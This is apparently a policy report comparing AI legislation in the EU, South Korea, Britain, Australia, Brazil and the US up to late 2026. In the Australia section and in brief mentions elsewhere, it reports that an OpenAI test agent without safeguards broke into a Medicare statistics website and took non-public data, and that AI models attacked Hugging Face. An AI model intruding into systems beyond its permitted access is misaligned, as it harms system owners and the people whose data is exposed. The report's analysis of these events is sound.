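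Anthropic supported SB 53, but in September 2025 two industry groups still opposed it, and three others, including CalChamber, opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. Even so, the objection is mostly right about California and New York. Their experience is consistent with the expectation Mengesha reported, that strict and costly rules pass only after an incident.

Illinois is a partial exception. Its audits will cost developers money and give outsiders access to their safety work, and legislators approved them without a public disaster to prompt them. But OpenAI and Anthropic evidently found the burden tolerable, and the audits don't start until 2028.

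A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The audit dates support that estimate, since SB 1047's audits would have started in January 2026 and those in Illinois start in January 2028. But the estimate depends on SB 1047 starting on time, and Colorado's act, signed the same year, never took effect. It is much harder to judge whether audits would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor would have had about six months to examine OpenAI's testing, and might not have found a flaw that OpenAI had missed.

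## The European Union and South Korea: broad laws that passed and were then softened or delayed

California and New York passed safety laws by requiring little of a few companies, whereas the European Union and South Korea passed comprehensive AI laws. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, days before they were due to start. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but its fines are small and the government has mostly agreed not to impose them yet.

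### How the EU passed its act

In most fields, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose an EU law. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office as the Commission's president. The Commission then published a policy paper, held a public consultation and released a full draft in April 2021. The draft listed the high-risk uses in an annex, so the supermarket in the hiring example could have checked the list and found that its ranking tool counted as high-risk. Canada's AIDA left that classification to later regulations.

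A proposal goes to the elected Parliament and to the Council, where national governments sit. Each adopts its own version, and then a few negotiators from both meet the Commission in private talks called trilogues. Parliament and the Council normally pass the agreed text. An EU bill can survive a leader's resignation, and a newly elected Parliament usually picks up unfinished bills. Still, the June 2024 elections worked as a deadline, because a new Parliament could have reopened the text. The outgoing Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

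The Commission also based its rules for high-risk AI largely on the way the EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices for decades. The law sets general safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. The manufacturer, or sometimes an outside body, checks the product against the requirements before it goes on sale. Under the AI Act, a software firm would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible before it sold a hiring tool. Legislators could therefore vote for "appropriate" accuracy without settling how to measure it. That made the act easier to pass, but companies would then have to wait for the standards.

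If broad bills stall simply because they face too many hurdles, it is hard to explain why the EU's law passed. An EU law needs a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and, usually, the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Canada's government faced fewer hurdles and still failed to pass its bill. One difference is that EU institutions exist largely to replace national rules with common ones. A broad EU law was a way to avoid a patchwork of 27 national laws, whereas the governors of Colorado and Connecticut cited the fear of a patchwork as a reason not to legislate.

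### ChatGPT and the fight over general-purpose models

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their use, so it was a poor fit for models with many uses, such as writing essays and computer code. Governments in the Council were already working on this gap when OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 6 December 2022, six days after the release, they agreed on a position that would have let the Commission later adapt some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems.

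The subject had come up before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT made it far more urgent. Parliament was still working on its own version, and in June 2023 it voted to put duties directly on the developers of what it called foundation models.

France, Germany and Italy objected. In November 2023 they circulated a paper proposing codes of conduct for these models instead of detailed legal duties, initially with no penalties. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that strict rules would hold them back against American rivals. The three countries had about 47% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population, so they needed only one more.

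Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for and reduce its dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. France still had reservations in 2024, but all 27 governments endorsed the text that February.

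A product launch does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, but this one clearly changed the law, and it also nearly kept it from passing. If Parliament had finished a year earlier, the act would probably have passed with weaker rules on general-purpose models and without the November crisis.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked the European Commission to pause the act for two years. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. But on 19 November, the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to amend the act and postpone its high-risk duties.

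According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the proposal would have started the duties six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, or twelve months after for AI in products such as medical devices. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council wanted fixed dates and chose those two. Companies gained certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

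The legislators nearly ran out of time. Talks failed in April 2026 over how to check AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament's two lead committees backed it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

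The original dates below come from the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and the new ones from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the omnibus.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
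| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

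By 5 December 2026, everything in the table applied except the high-risk duties. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, as the Korean technology news article *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026) noted. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The act's rules on general-purpose models, the part that most resembles a frontier AI law, started on time, while its broader high-risk duties were delayed. The general-purpose rules directly affect a few dozen developers at most, whereas the high-risk duties reach employers, banks, hospitals, police forces and their suppliers. Developers of general-purpose models could also follow a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission. The code was late but was ready in July 2025, three weeks before the rules took effect. The standards for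 the high-risk duties were also late, and they needed agreement across a whole technical community. Similarly, in the United States, the narrow SB 53 survived while Colorado's broader 2024 act did not.

Besides moving dates, the omnibus replaced a duty to make sure that staff understand AI with a weaker one to support their learning, and it moved AI in machinery to separate machinery rules. It also strengthened the act in places, giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, detailed powers to inspect and fine companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models.

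Legislators also added the ban on "nudification" apps to the November proposal. Around the New Year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Legislators gave the ban a lead time of about four months, even though they delayed the rules for high-risk systems by another 16 months.

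### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for delay is that the standards bodies had missed their deadlines and many governments were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the act. The omnibus gives these delays as the reasons for changing the dates. If the rules had applied from August 2026, the software firm would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and some applicants might have had no working authority to complain to.

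The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) put more weight on competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report for the EU that heavy digital regulation was holding back European companies. The high-risk duties had not started, so they can't have done much of that harm, although preparing for them costs money. Concern about competitiveness, unlike the late standards, does explain why the omnibus also narrowed some duties permanently.

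Opponents of the delay could reply that companies don't strictly need the standards, because following an official standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance but it can also show compliance in its own way. The governments that were late in naming authorities also voted for more time because authorities were missing. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible and to consider leaving some duties on the old timetable.

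The delay also permanently exempts some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the software firm starts selling its hiring tool in mid-2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Under the old date, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale. Hiring software changes often, so many tools will lose this exemption fairly soon, but a company now has a reason to release early and call later changes minor.

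On balance, the missing standards justified some delay for the duties that depended on them. They are a weaker reason to postpone simple duties. Telling applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help judge them, for example, needs no technical standard.

The difficulty of passing a law does not seem to protect it from later changes. The act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while the omnibus, which had to go through the same three institutions, took eight months. The deadline helped speed up the omnibus, because if the negotiators had failed, the duties would have started without standards, and hardly anyone in government wanted that.

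### South Korea's second attempt

South Korea's science and technology ministry put an AI law on its agenda in 2019, and members of the National Assembly proposed the first bills in 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged the pending bills into one, but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission had criticized a clause under which the state was to allow AI first and regulate it later.

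Members of the new Assembly introduced 19 bills, which a committee merged on 26 November 2024 into one that left out that clause. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly overturned the declaration within hours and impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act with what Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls "overwhelming bipartisan support". It impeached the acting president the next day.

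Prorogation ended Canada's AIDA eleven days after South Korea's Assembly voted on its AI bill. The Assembly sits for a fixed term whatever happens to the president, and the bill had already left its main committee when the crisis began. The crisis therefore doesn't explain why the act passed, though it may have discouraged members from reading it closely. The chair of the Assembly's legislation committee wanted the bill to go ahead "with the passenger doors open" and thought later amendments could deal with anything unfinished.

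That remark comes from Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the fullest account of the act's passage. Park, a law professor in Seoul, had advised the ministry against copying the EU and has since worked on proposals to amend the act, so the account is partly an insider's argument against it. Park argues that the ministry chose a broad law to extend its own authority. To win votes, it combined support for the AI industry with AI regulation in one bill. Companies and conservatives got data centres, research money and help for startups, while progressives and civil society groups got safeguards.

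Bundling had slowed AIDA, which Canada tied to a disputed privacy reform, but Korea combined AI regulation with industrial policy that many legislators wanted. The think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) is more critical of the Korean combination and warns that blunt regulatory mandates could undermine the law's measures to promote AI.

### Duties, fines and the grace period

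The act's main category is "high-impact" AI, a term that Park traces to AIDA. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists hiring, lending, health care, energy, drinking water, transport, student assessment and several other uses. Companies that provide these systems need a risk management plan, a way to explain results, human oversight and records. Companies must also tell users in advance when a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio.

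South Korea's law requires developers of the most powerful models to identify and reduce risks. This requirement covers models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could broadly affect fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

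The maximum fine under South Korea's act is 30 million won, about $20,000. For a foreign company with yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds for needing a representative, that is 0.003% of revenue. The EU's act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk rules. The Korean ministry has also set a grace period of at least a year, in which it generally won't investigate or fine anyone unless there is serious social harm, such as loss of life or a violation of human rights.

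The ministry also softened the act less visibly. The act requires companies to protect "users", and Park explains that the ministry's detailed rules count many businesses that deploy AI as users rather than as regulated companies. In the hiring example, the software firm would have to protect the supermarket. The applicant is neither a customer nor a user, and would benefit directly only from an impact assessment, which the act tells companies to try to carry out. So although the Korean act lists much the same uses as Colorado's original act, it may do much less for a person rejected by a hiring tool.

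South Korea also considered a formal postponement. In September 2025 the National Human Rights Commission urged the Assembly to be careful about delaying the regulatory parts of the law, and those parts took effect on time. A grace period weakens the law less than a postponement would, because the duties already apply and the ministry can act after a serious incident. But a company that ignores the labelling rules in 2026 will usually not be fined.

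The Assembly passed a first set of amendments in December 2025, before the act applied, mostly to encourage the use of AI in the public sector and improve access for vulnerable groups. Members introduced nine more amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026), a report on the Korean site iNews24. One would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and a third would drop the labelling duty for simple photo edits. With a broad law in place, legislators can at least amend it when a new problem appears, as the EU did with nudification apps.

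No AI disaster prompted the Basic Act, a broad law that took more than four years. South Korea did have a scandal in August 2024 over sexual deepfakes, many of them of schoolgirls, but the Assembly responded to that within weeks by making it a crime to possess or watch such material.

### What the two laws share

A persistent sponsor is the clearest feature the EU and Korean laws share. The Commission and the Korean ministry each spent years on a draft, stood to gain authority from it and kept going after setbacks. Canada's industry department also drafted a bill that would have given it more power, so an ambitious sponsor isn't enough. But that bill, AIDA, depended on one government surviving, while the EU and Korean bills could outlast a change of leader. The Korean ministry came back with another bill after losing its first, which Canada's new government chose not to do.

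A broad AI bill does not need light duties to pass. Korea's fines are tiny, but the EU and Colorado both passed heavy duties with large penalties. Light duties seem to matter more for whether a law takes effect on schedule. Korea's act started on its original date, while the EU and Colorado both postponed the demanding parts of theirs.

The effect of deferred enforcement on whether a bill passes is harder to judge because nearly everyone tried it. The EU gave companies two to three years, Colorado about 20 months, and Korea one year followed by the grace period. AIDA also promised a slow start and still failed, so deferral alone isn't enough to pass a bill. It probably helps, as it did when Polis decided to sign Colorado's act.

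The evidence from two cases is suggestive at best. Institutions seem to better explain why these laws passed, while the weight and reach of the duties seem to better explain which parts took effect on time. Korea's grace period can end in January 2027 at the earliest, and the EU's duties on hiring and lending are due in December 2027. If Korea starts fining companies and the EU keeps to its new date, the slow start will have been a way of phasing in a broad law. If both extend their deadlines again, the delays will look more like a condition for having a broad law even on paper.

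## Britain, Australia and Brazil: a bill not introduced, a plan dropped, a bill held in the second chamber

The EU and South Korea passed broad AI laws and then eased them. Britain, Australia and Brazil had all started work on AI legislation by 2024, but none finished. Britain's government promised a bill and never introduced it. Australia's government consulted on mandatory rules and then dropped them. Brazil's bill passed the Senate but stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. Australia changed its mind again in July 2026. Two months later it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, so it is possible to compare its plans before and after an alarming event.

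### Britain: two years of promises

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose to rely on existing regulators rather than pass an AI law. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's legislative plans, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

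Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate in 2025 to make AI companies' voluntary agreements on model testing legally binding. By February 2025, Labour insiders were telling reporters that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration and to avoid putting off AI companies. In June, after a long fight with the House of Lords over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright but would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. He changed jobs in September 2025, before any AI bill had been introduced.

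The second reason for delay resembles the one that held up Canada's AIDA, which had to wait for a disputed privacy reform. Few groups in Britain have reason to oppose a bill about a handful of AI developers, but a bill that also settles copyright has to satisfy newspapers, musicians, publishers and the whole technology industry.

British ministers could have introduced the frontier bill at any time and chose not to, so veto points don't explain the delay. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and by convention the Lords does not block a manifesto promise. Parliament also passed the other half of the manifesto's sentence on AI, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which became law in June 2025 as part of a wider act on data.

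A backbench bill can achieve little without government support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, wrote a short bill to create an AI regulator, and the Lords passed it in May 2024. It lapsed when Parliament closed for the election. He introduced it again in 2025, but the government did not adopt it.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham inherited the promise when he became prime minister in 2026. That September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. But Burnham was already planning to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 22 September 2026).

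He gave details on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The day before, the government's AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that there is no known method for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute as finding no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

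Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Its four guardrails, as listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), are:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
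- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but developers can still refuse. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the government has put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

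Britain has less reason than Canada to put an international agreement first, because one frontier developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. G20 agreements also aren't legally binding. If the compact succeeds, Britain will need a law to make developers report incidents and admit inspectors, and that law would look much like the one Labour promised in 2024. Ministers could draft it while they negotiate. If they wait for the talks to finish, a bill is unlikely to reach Parliament before 2028.

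That autumn, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools, and he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. Parliament was already considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for services such as health, energy and water and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government said it would add a commitment to review whether its own services should be covered. As in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the political response went into an existing bill.

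### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia's proposal was much broader than Britain's. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. The guardrails would also have applied to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use. Husic asked the public whether to put them into existing laws, a framework law or a new AI act. In the meantime, companies could follow a nearly identical voluntary standard published the same day.

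Husic lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails because they might discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails. It stressed economic benefits, relied on existing laws and promised an AI Safety Institute, according to The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025). Ministers were still defending this position in April 2026. A Senate committee had recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI in November 2024, but the government replied that it would continue to rely mainly on established laws (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026).

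Three months later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI. In a speech on 15 July, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said the government aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Most of the detail concerned data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and AI companies could not train on Australian work unless the artist controlled its use and price. Albanese said the goal was not to legislate for every possible risk.

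No AI disaster preceded this change. Albanese explained it by pointing to social media. Australia had banned children under 16 from having accounts, more than 20 countries had adopted or were adopting age limits, and he asked the audience to imagine if the world had acted ten years earlier. He also thought Australia would soon lose its leverage over AI companies, which wanted its land and energy and would have less reason to negotiate once they had built there.

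Australia's AI policy then changed in both of the ways Baumgartner and Jones describe. Its image moved from productivity towards national control, and its venue changed too. PM&C's *Office of AI* describes a new unit in the prime minister's department that will design the standards and the legislation behind them. On 20 July the government added a list of consumer safety priorities, including a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to build in safety from the start. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). So the move back towards regulation was well under way before anyone in government knew about the breach.

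### The Medicare breach

Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and testing. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to Parliament.

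OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learned of it only nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

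Albanese made the breach public later that month. It was one of at least four involving Australian government websites, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the intrusions and for how it had handled them.

The breach did little direct damage but showed that greater harm was possible, so it mostly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The timing is a less certain fit because OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks before the public did. Senior politicians, however, had only a few days' warning, too little time to settle on a reassuring story. According to Information Age, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

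PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the government ordered, called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks and had worked poorly in this incident. It described the incident as a "galvanising opportunity" to prepare for worse ones, a view close to that of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs.

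### What Australia has announced since

On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties on companies that break safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks, secure models during development and after release, and keep publishing safety and security frameworks.

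None of this is law, and by 5 December the government had not introduced a bill. It also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but several only ask officials to consider changes. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and another is to consider criminal law reform, which might include an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date.

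| | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Plans of July and August 2026 | Plans of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing laws and voluntary guidance | Mandatory national standards | The same standards, with safety and security duties added |
| Main subjects | Economic benefits, adoption of AI | Data centres, copyright, consumer safety | Frontier models and cyber incidents as well |
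| Specific duties for frontier developers | None | None announced | Security controls, risk assessments, independent checks, incident reports |
| New body | AI Safety Institute | Office of AI, to coordinate policy | Regulator with power to penalise |
| Legislation expected | None planned | Early 2027 | 2027 |

The expected date hardly moved after the breach, but the planned law changed a good deal. The new duties also match the government's main complaint, which was that OpenAI had taken so long to report the breach. The focusing-event account predicts this pattern, although Canada's bill probably changed little after Tumbler Ridge.

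### How much of this the breach caused

A lot else changed between August and November. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, and further incidents at several companies alarmed people around the world in September. In October some Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Data centres were already contentious, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for approval of large projects. Australia also had more legislation to copy than in 2024, because three American states had passed frontier AI laws. The American government was pushing against regulation, and had already objected to Australia's social media rules.

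Britain and Canada are roughly comparable to Australia. Both went through the same worldwide alarm, and both have Westminster systems in which the government controls the lower house. But neither had discovered a frontier developer's agent inside a government website, and neither announced a law on frontier developers that autumn. This is some reason to think the breach, and not just worldwide alarm, led to Australia's new duties.

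But Australia had also been planning an AI bill since July, with an office to draft it and a date for introducing it, so new duties could be added to the bill. Britain had a two-year-old promise and no published draft. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the breach from the effect of having a bill planned, and both may have been necessary. Australian officials had also consulted on testing and oversight of general-purpose models in 2024, so they had probably already considered some of November's ideas.

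Working papers from the Office of AI dated August 2026 would help show whether the government had planned security and reporting duties for frontier developers before the breach. If it had, the breach mostly gave Albanese an occasion to announce them, but his July speech gives little sign of such plans. Without the breach, the 2027 bill would probably still have arrived on time and dealt mainly with data centres and copyright, perhaps with lighter safety rules.

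The government will face a harder test when it publishes the text. Labor needs votes from other parties to pass a bill in the Senate, and by then companies will have had months to object and the breach will be more than half a year old. The government also has plenty of room to retreat, because it used the word "consider".

### Brazil: through the Senate and into a queue

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 got much further than the British bill or the Australian plan. A commission of legal scholars drafted it for the Senate during 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it in May 2023. Like the EU's act, it bans a few uses of AI and puts heavier duties on high-risk ones, including hiring. It also gives rights to the people affected, so a job applicant ranked unfairly by the software firm's tool could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. Fines can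 reach R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation or 2% of revenue.

Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill by voice vote on 10 December 2024. To get it passed, the bill's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed from the high-risk list the algorithms that recommend and distribute social media content. Opposition senators had feared that regulators would use the provision to censor political speech. The same fear had already stopped a bill on online disinformation, which the Senate passed in 2020 but the Chamber never did. Removing the algorithms was therefore a sensible trade, though they are among the uses of AI that affect the most people. The senators kept a rule that developers must pay for copyrighted work they use in training, which pleased artists but gave technology companies a strong reason to continue their opposition in the Chamber.

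The Chamber received the bill in March 2025 and set up a special committee in May. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, held months of hearings, and the plan to vote by the end of the year slipped. The disputes included copyright and how far the high-risk duties would hold back Brazilian firms. The Senate's bill also had a constitutional problem, because it gave new functions to federal agencies and only the president can propose a law that does so. In December 2025, the government sent Congress a separate bill to fix this.

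Bill 2338 was last confirmed to be with that committee, which had not voted by the start of 2026. A general election in October 2026 shortened the legislative year. The delay need not kill the bill. The Chamber's rules shelve most unfinished bills when its four-year term ends, next at the end of January 2027, but they exempt bills that came from the Senate, as this one did. If the Chamber amends the bill, the Senate still has to decide on the changes.

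Another Brazilian bill shows how public alarm can get a bill passed once it is waiting in the second chamber. In late 2024 the Senate also approved a bill to protect children online and sent it to the Chamber, where it waited. On 6 August 2025 a YouTuber known as Felca released a video about the sexual exploitation of children on social media, and tens of millions of people watched it. Deputies already had a finished text that addressed the harm in the news, so they passed it two weeks later, and President Lula signed it in September. The AI bill was in the same chamber, with the same majority, and did not advance.

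### Where the decision was made

Ministers in Britain and Australia never introduced a broad or frontier AI bill, so neither parliament had a government bill to reject. Brazil is the only one of the three countries where a chamber passed a bill with serious prospects of becoming law. Counting veto points would have predicted the opposite ranking, because Brazil has two powerful chambers, a president who can veto, and a Congress split among many parties.

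A defender of the friction theory could answer that friction comes earlier in parliamentary systems. Ministers who expect a damaging fight with industry or Washington don't introduce a bill, so no vote is lost. That is plausible for Britain, where the reported reasons were about how others would react. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a government that doesn't much care about the issue won't introduce a bill either. The two kinds of government might behave differently when pressure rises. Australia's ministers returned to legislation within eight months of dropping it, which suggests that their objection was never very strong.

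In Australia, the events of 2026 led the government to add frontier safety to a bill it had already decided to write. In Britain, they produced a diplomatic plan, a cabinet committee and money for defence against attacks, but did not advance the 2024 promise. Brazil provides the least evidence about whether alarm restarts a stalled AI bill, because the Chamber was already working through its text. A vote there after September 2026 could as easily come from finishing the copyright negotiations as from anything an AI agent did.

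## The US Congress: proposals since 2023 and the alarm of autumn 2026

Britain, Australia and Brazil each had one main AI bill or plan, whereas members of the US Congress have written well over a hundred AI bills since 2023. Congress has passed neither a comprehensive AI law nor a frontier safety law. In September 2026, AI agents hacked outside systems, and people at the leading developers publicly warned of disaster. Senators were already negotiating a safety bill, but the talks had stopped by the end of the month. The executive branch had acted on frontier models three months earlier, without waiting for Congress.

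### From the Senate forums to the vote of 99 to 1

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups advised senators there. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, which called for federal spending on AI research outside defence to reach $32 billion a year. It contained no bill and left legislation to existing committees.

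The committees produced little. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would have required companies to publish reports on high-impact AI systems and to test and certify the most critical ones. This was about as close as Congress came to a comprehensive AI law, but the full Senate never voted on it. Another bill in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. Both bills lapsed in January 2025, because unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress.

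Narrow bills did better in Congress too. The Take It Down Act became law in 2025. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills.

By 2025 the main dispute had moved from what a federal law should require to whether states could keep their AI laws. That May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money and negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, fearing that it would weaken protections for children and musicians, and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1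 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban was certain to lose.

In December 2025 President Trump revived preemption with an executive order that called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws (Roll Call, 2026). An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so Trump also told officials to draft a federal law that would. Blackburn had objected to limiting the states without a federal law to replace theirs. In March 2026 she released her own draft of nearly 300 pages, the "Trump America AI Act", which combined AI and internet proposals from both parties.

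The White House published its blueprint for Congress the same month. It asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI development, protect children and creators, and shield households from higher electricity bills. It advised against creating a new AI regulator and proposed few requirements for frontier developers.

### Why preemption is both the price and the obstacle

Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 election, so a bill that every Republican supported still needed at least seven more votes. A federal AI law appeals to many Republicans and most AI companies because it would replace state laws. Without preemption, it would add another set of rules to those in California, New York and Illinois. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori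 Trahan (D-Massachusetts) argued more broadly that AI risks cross state lines and that a framework has to come from both parties to survive changes of government.

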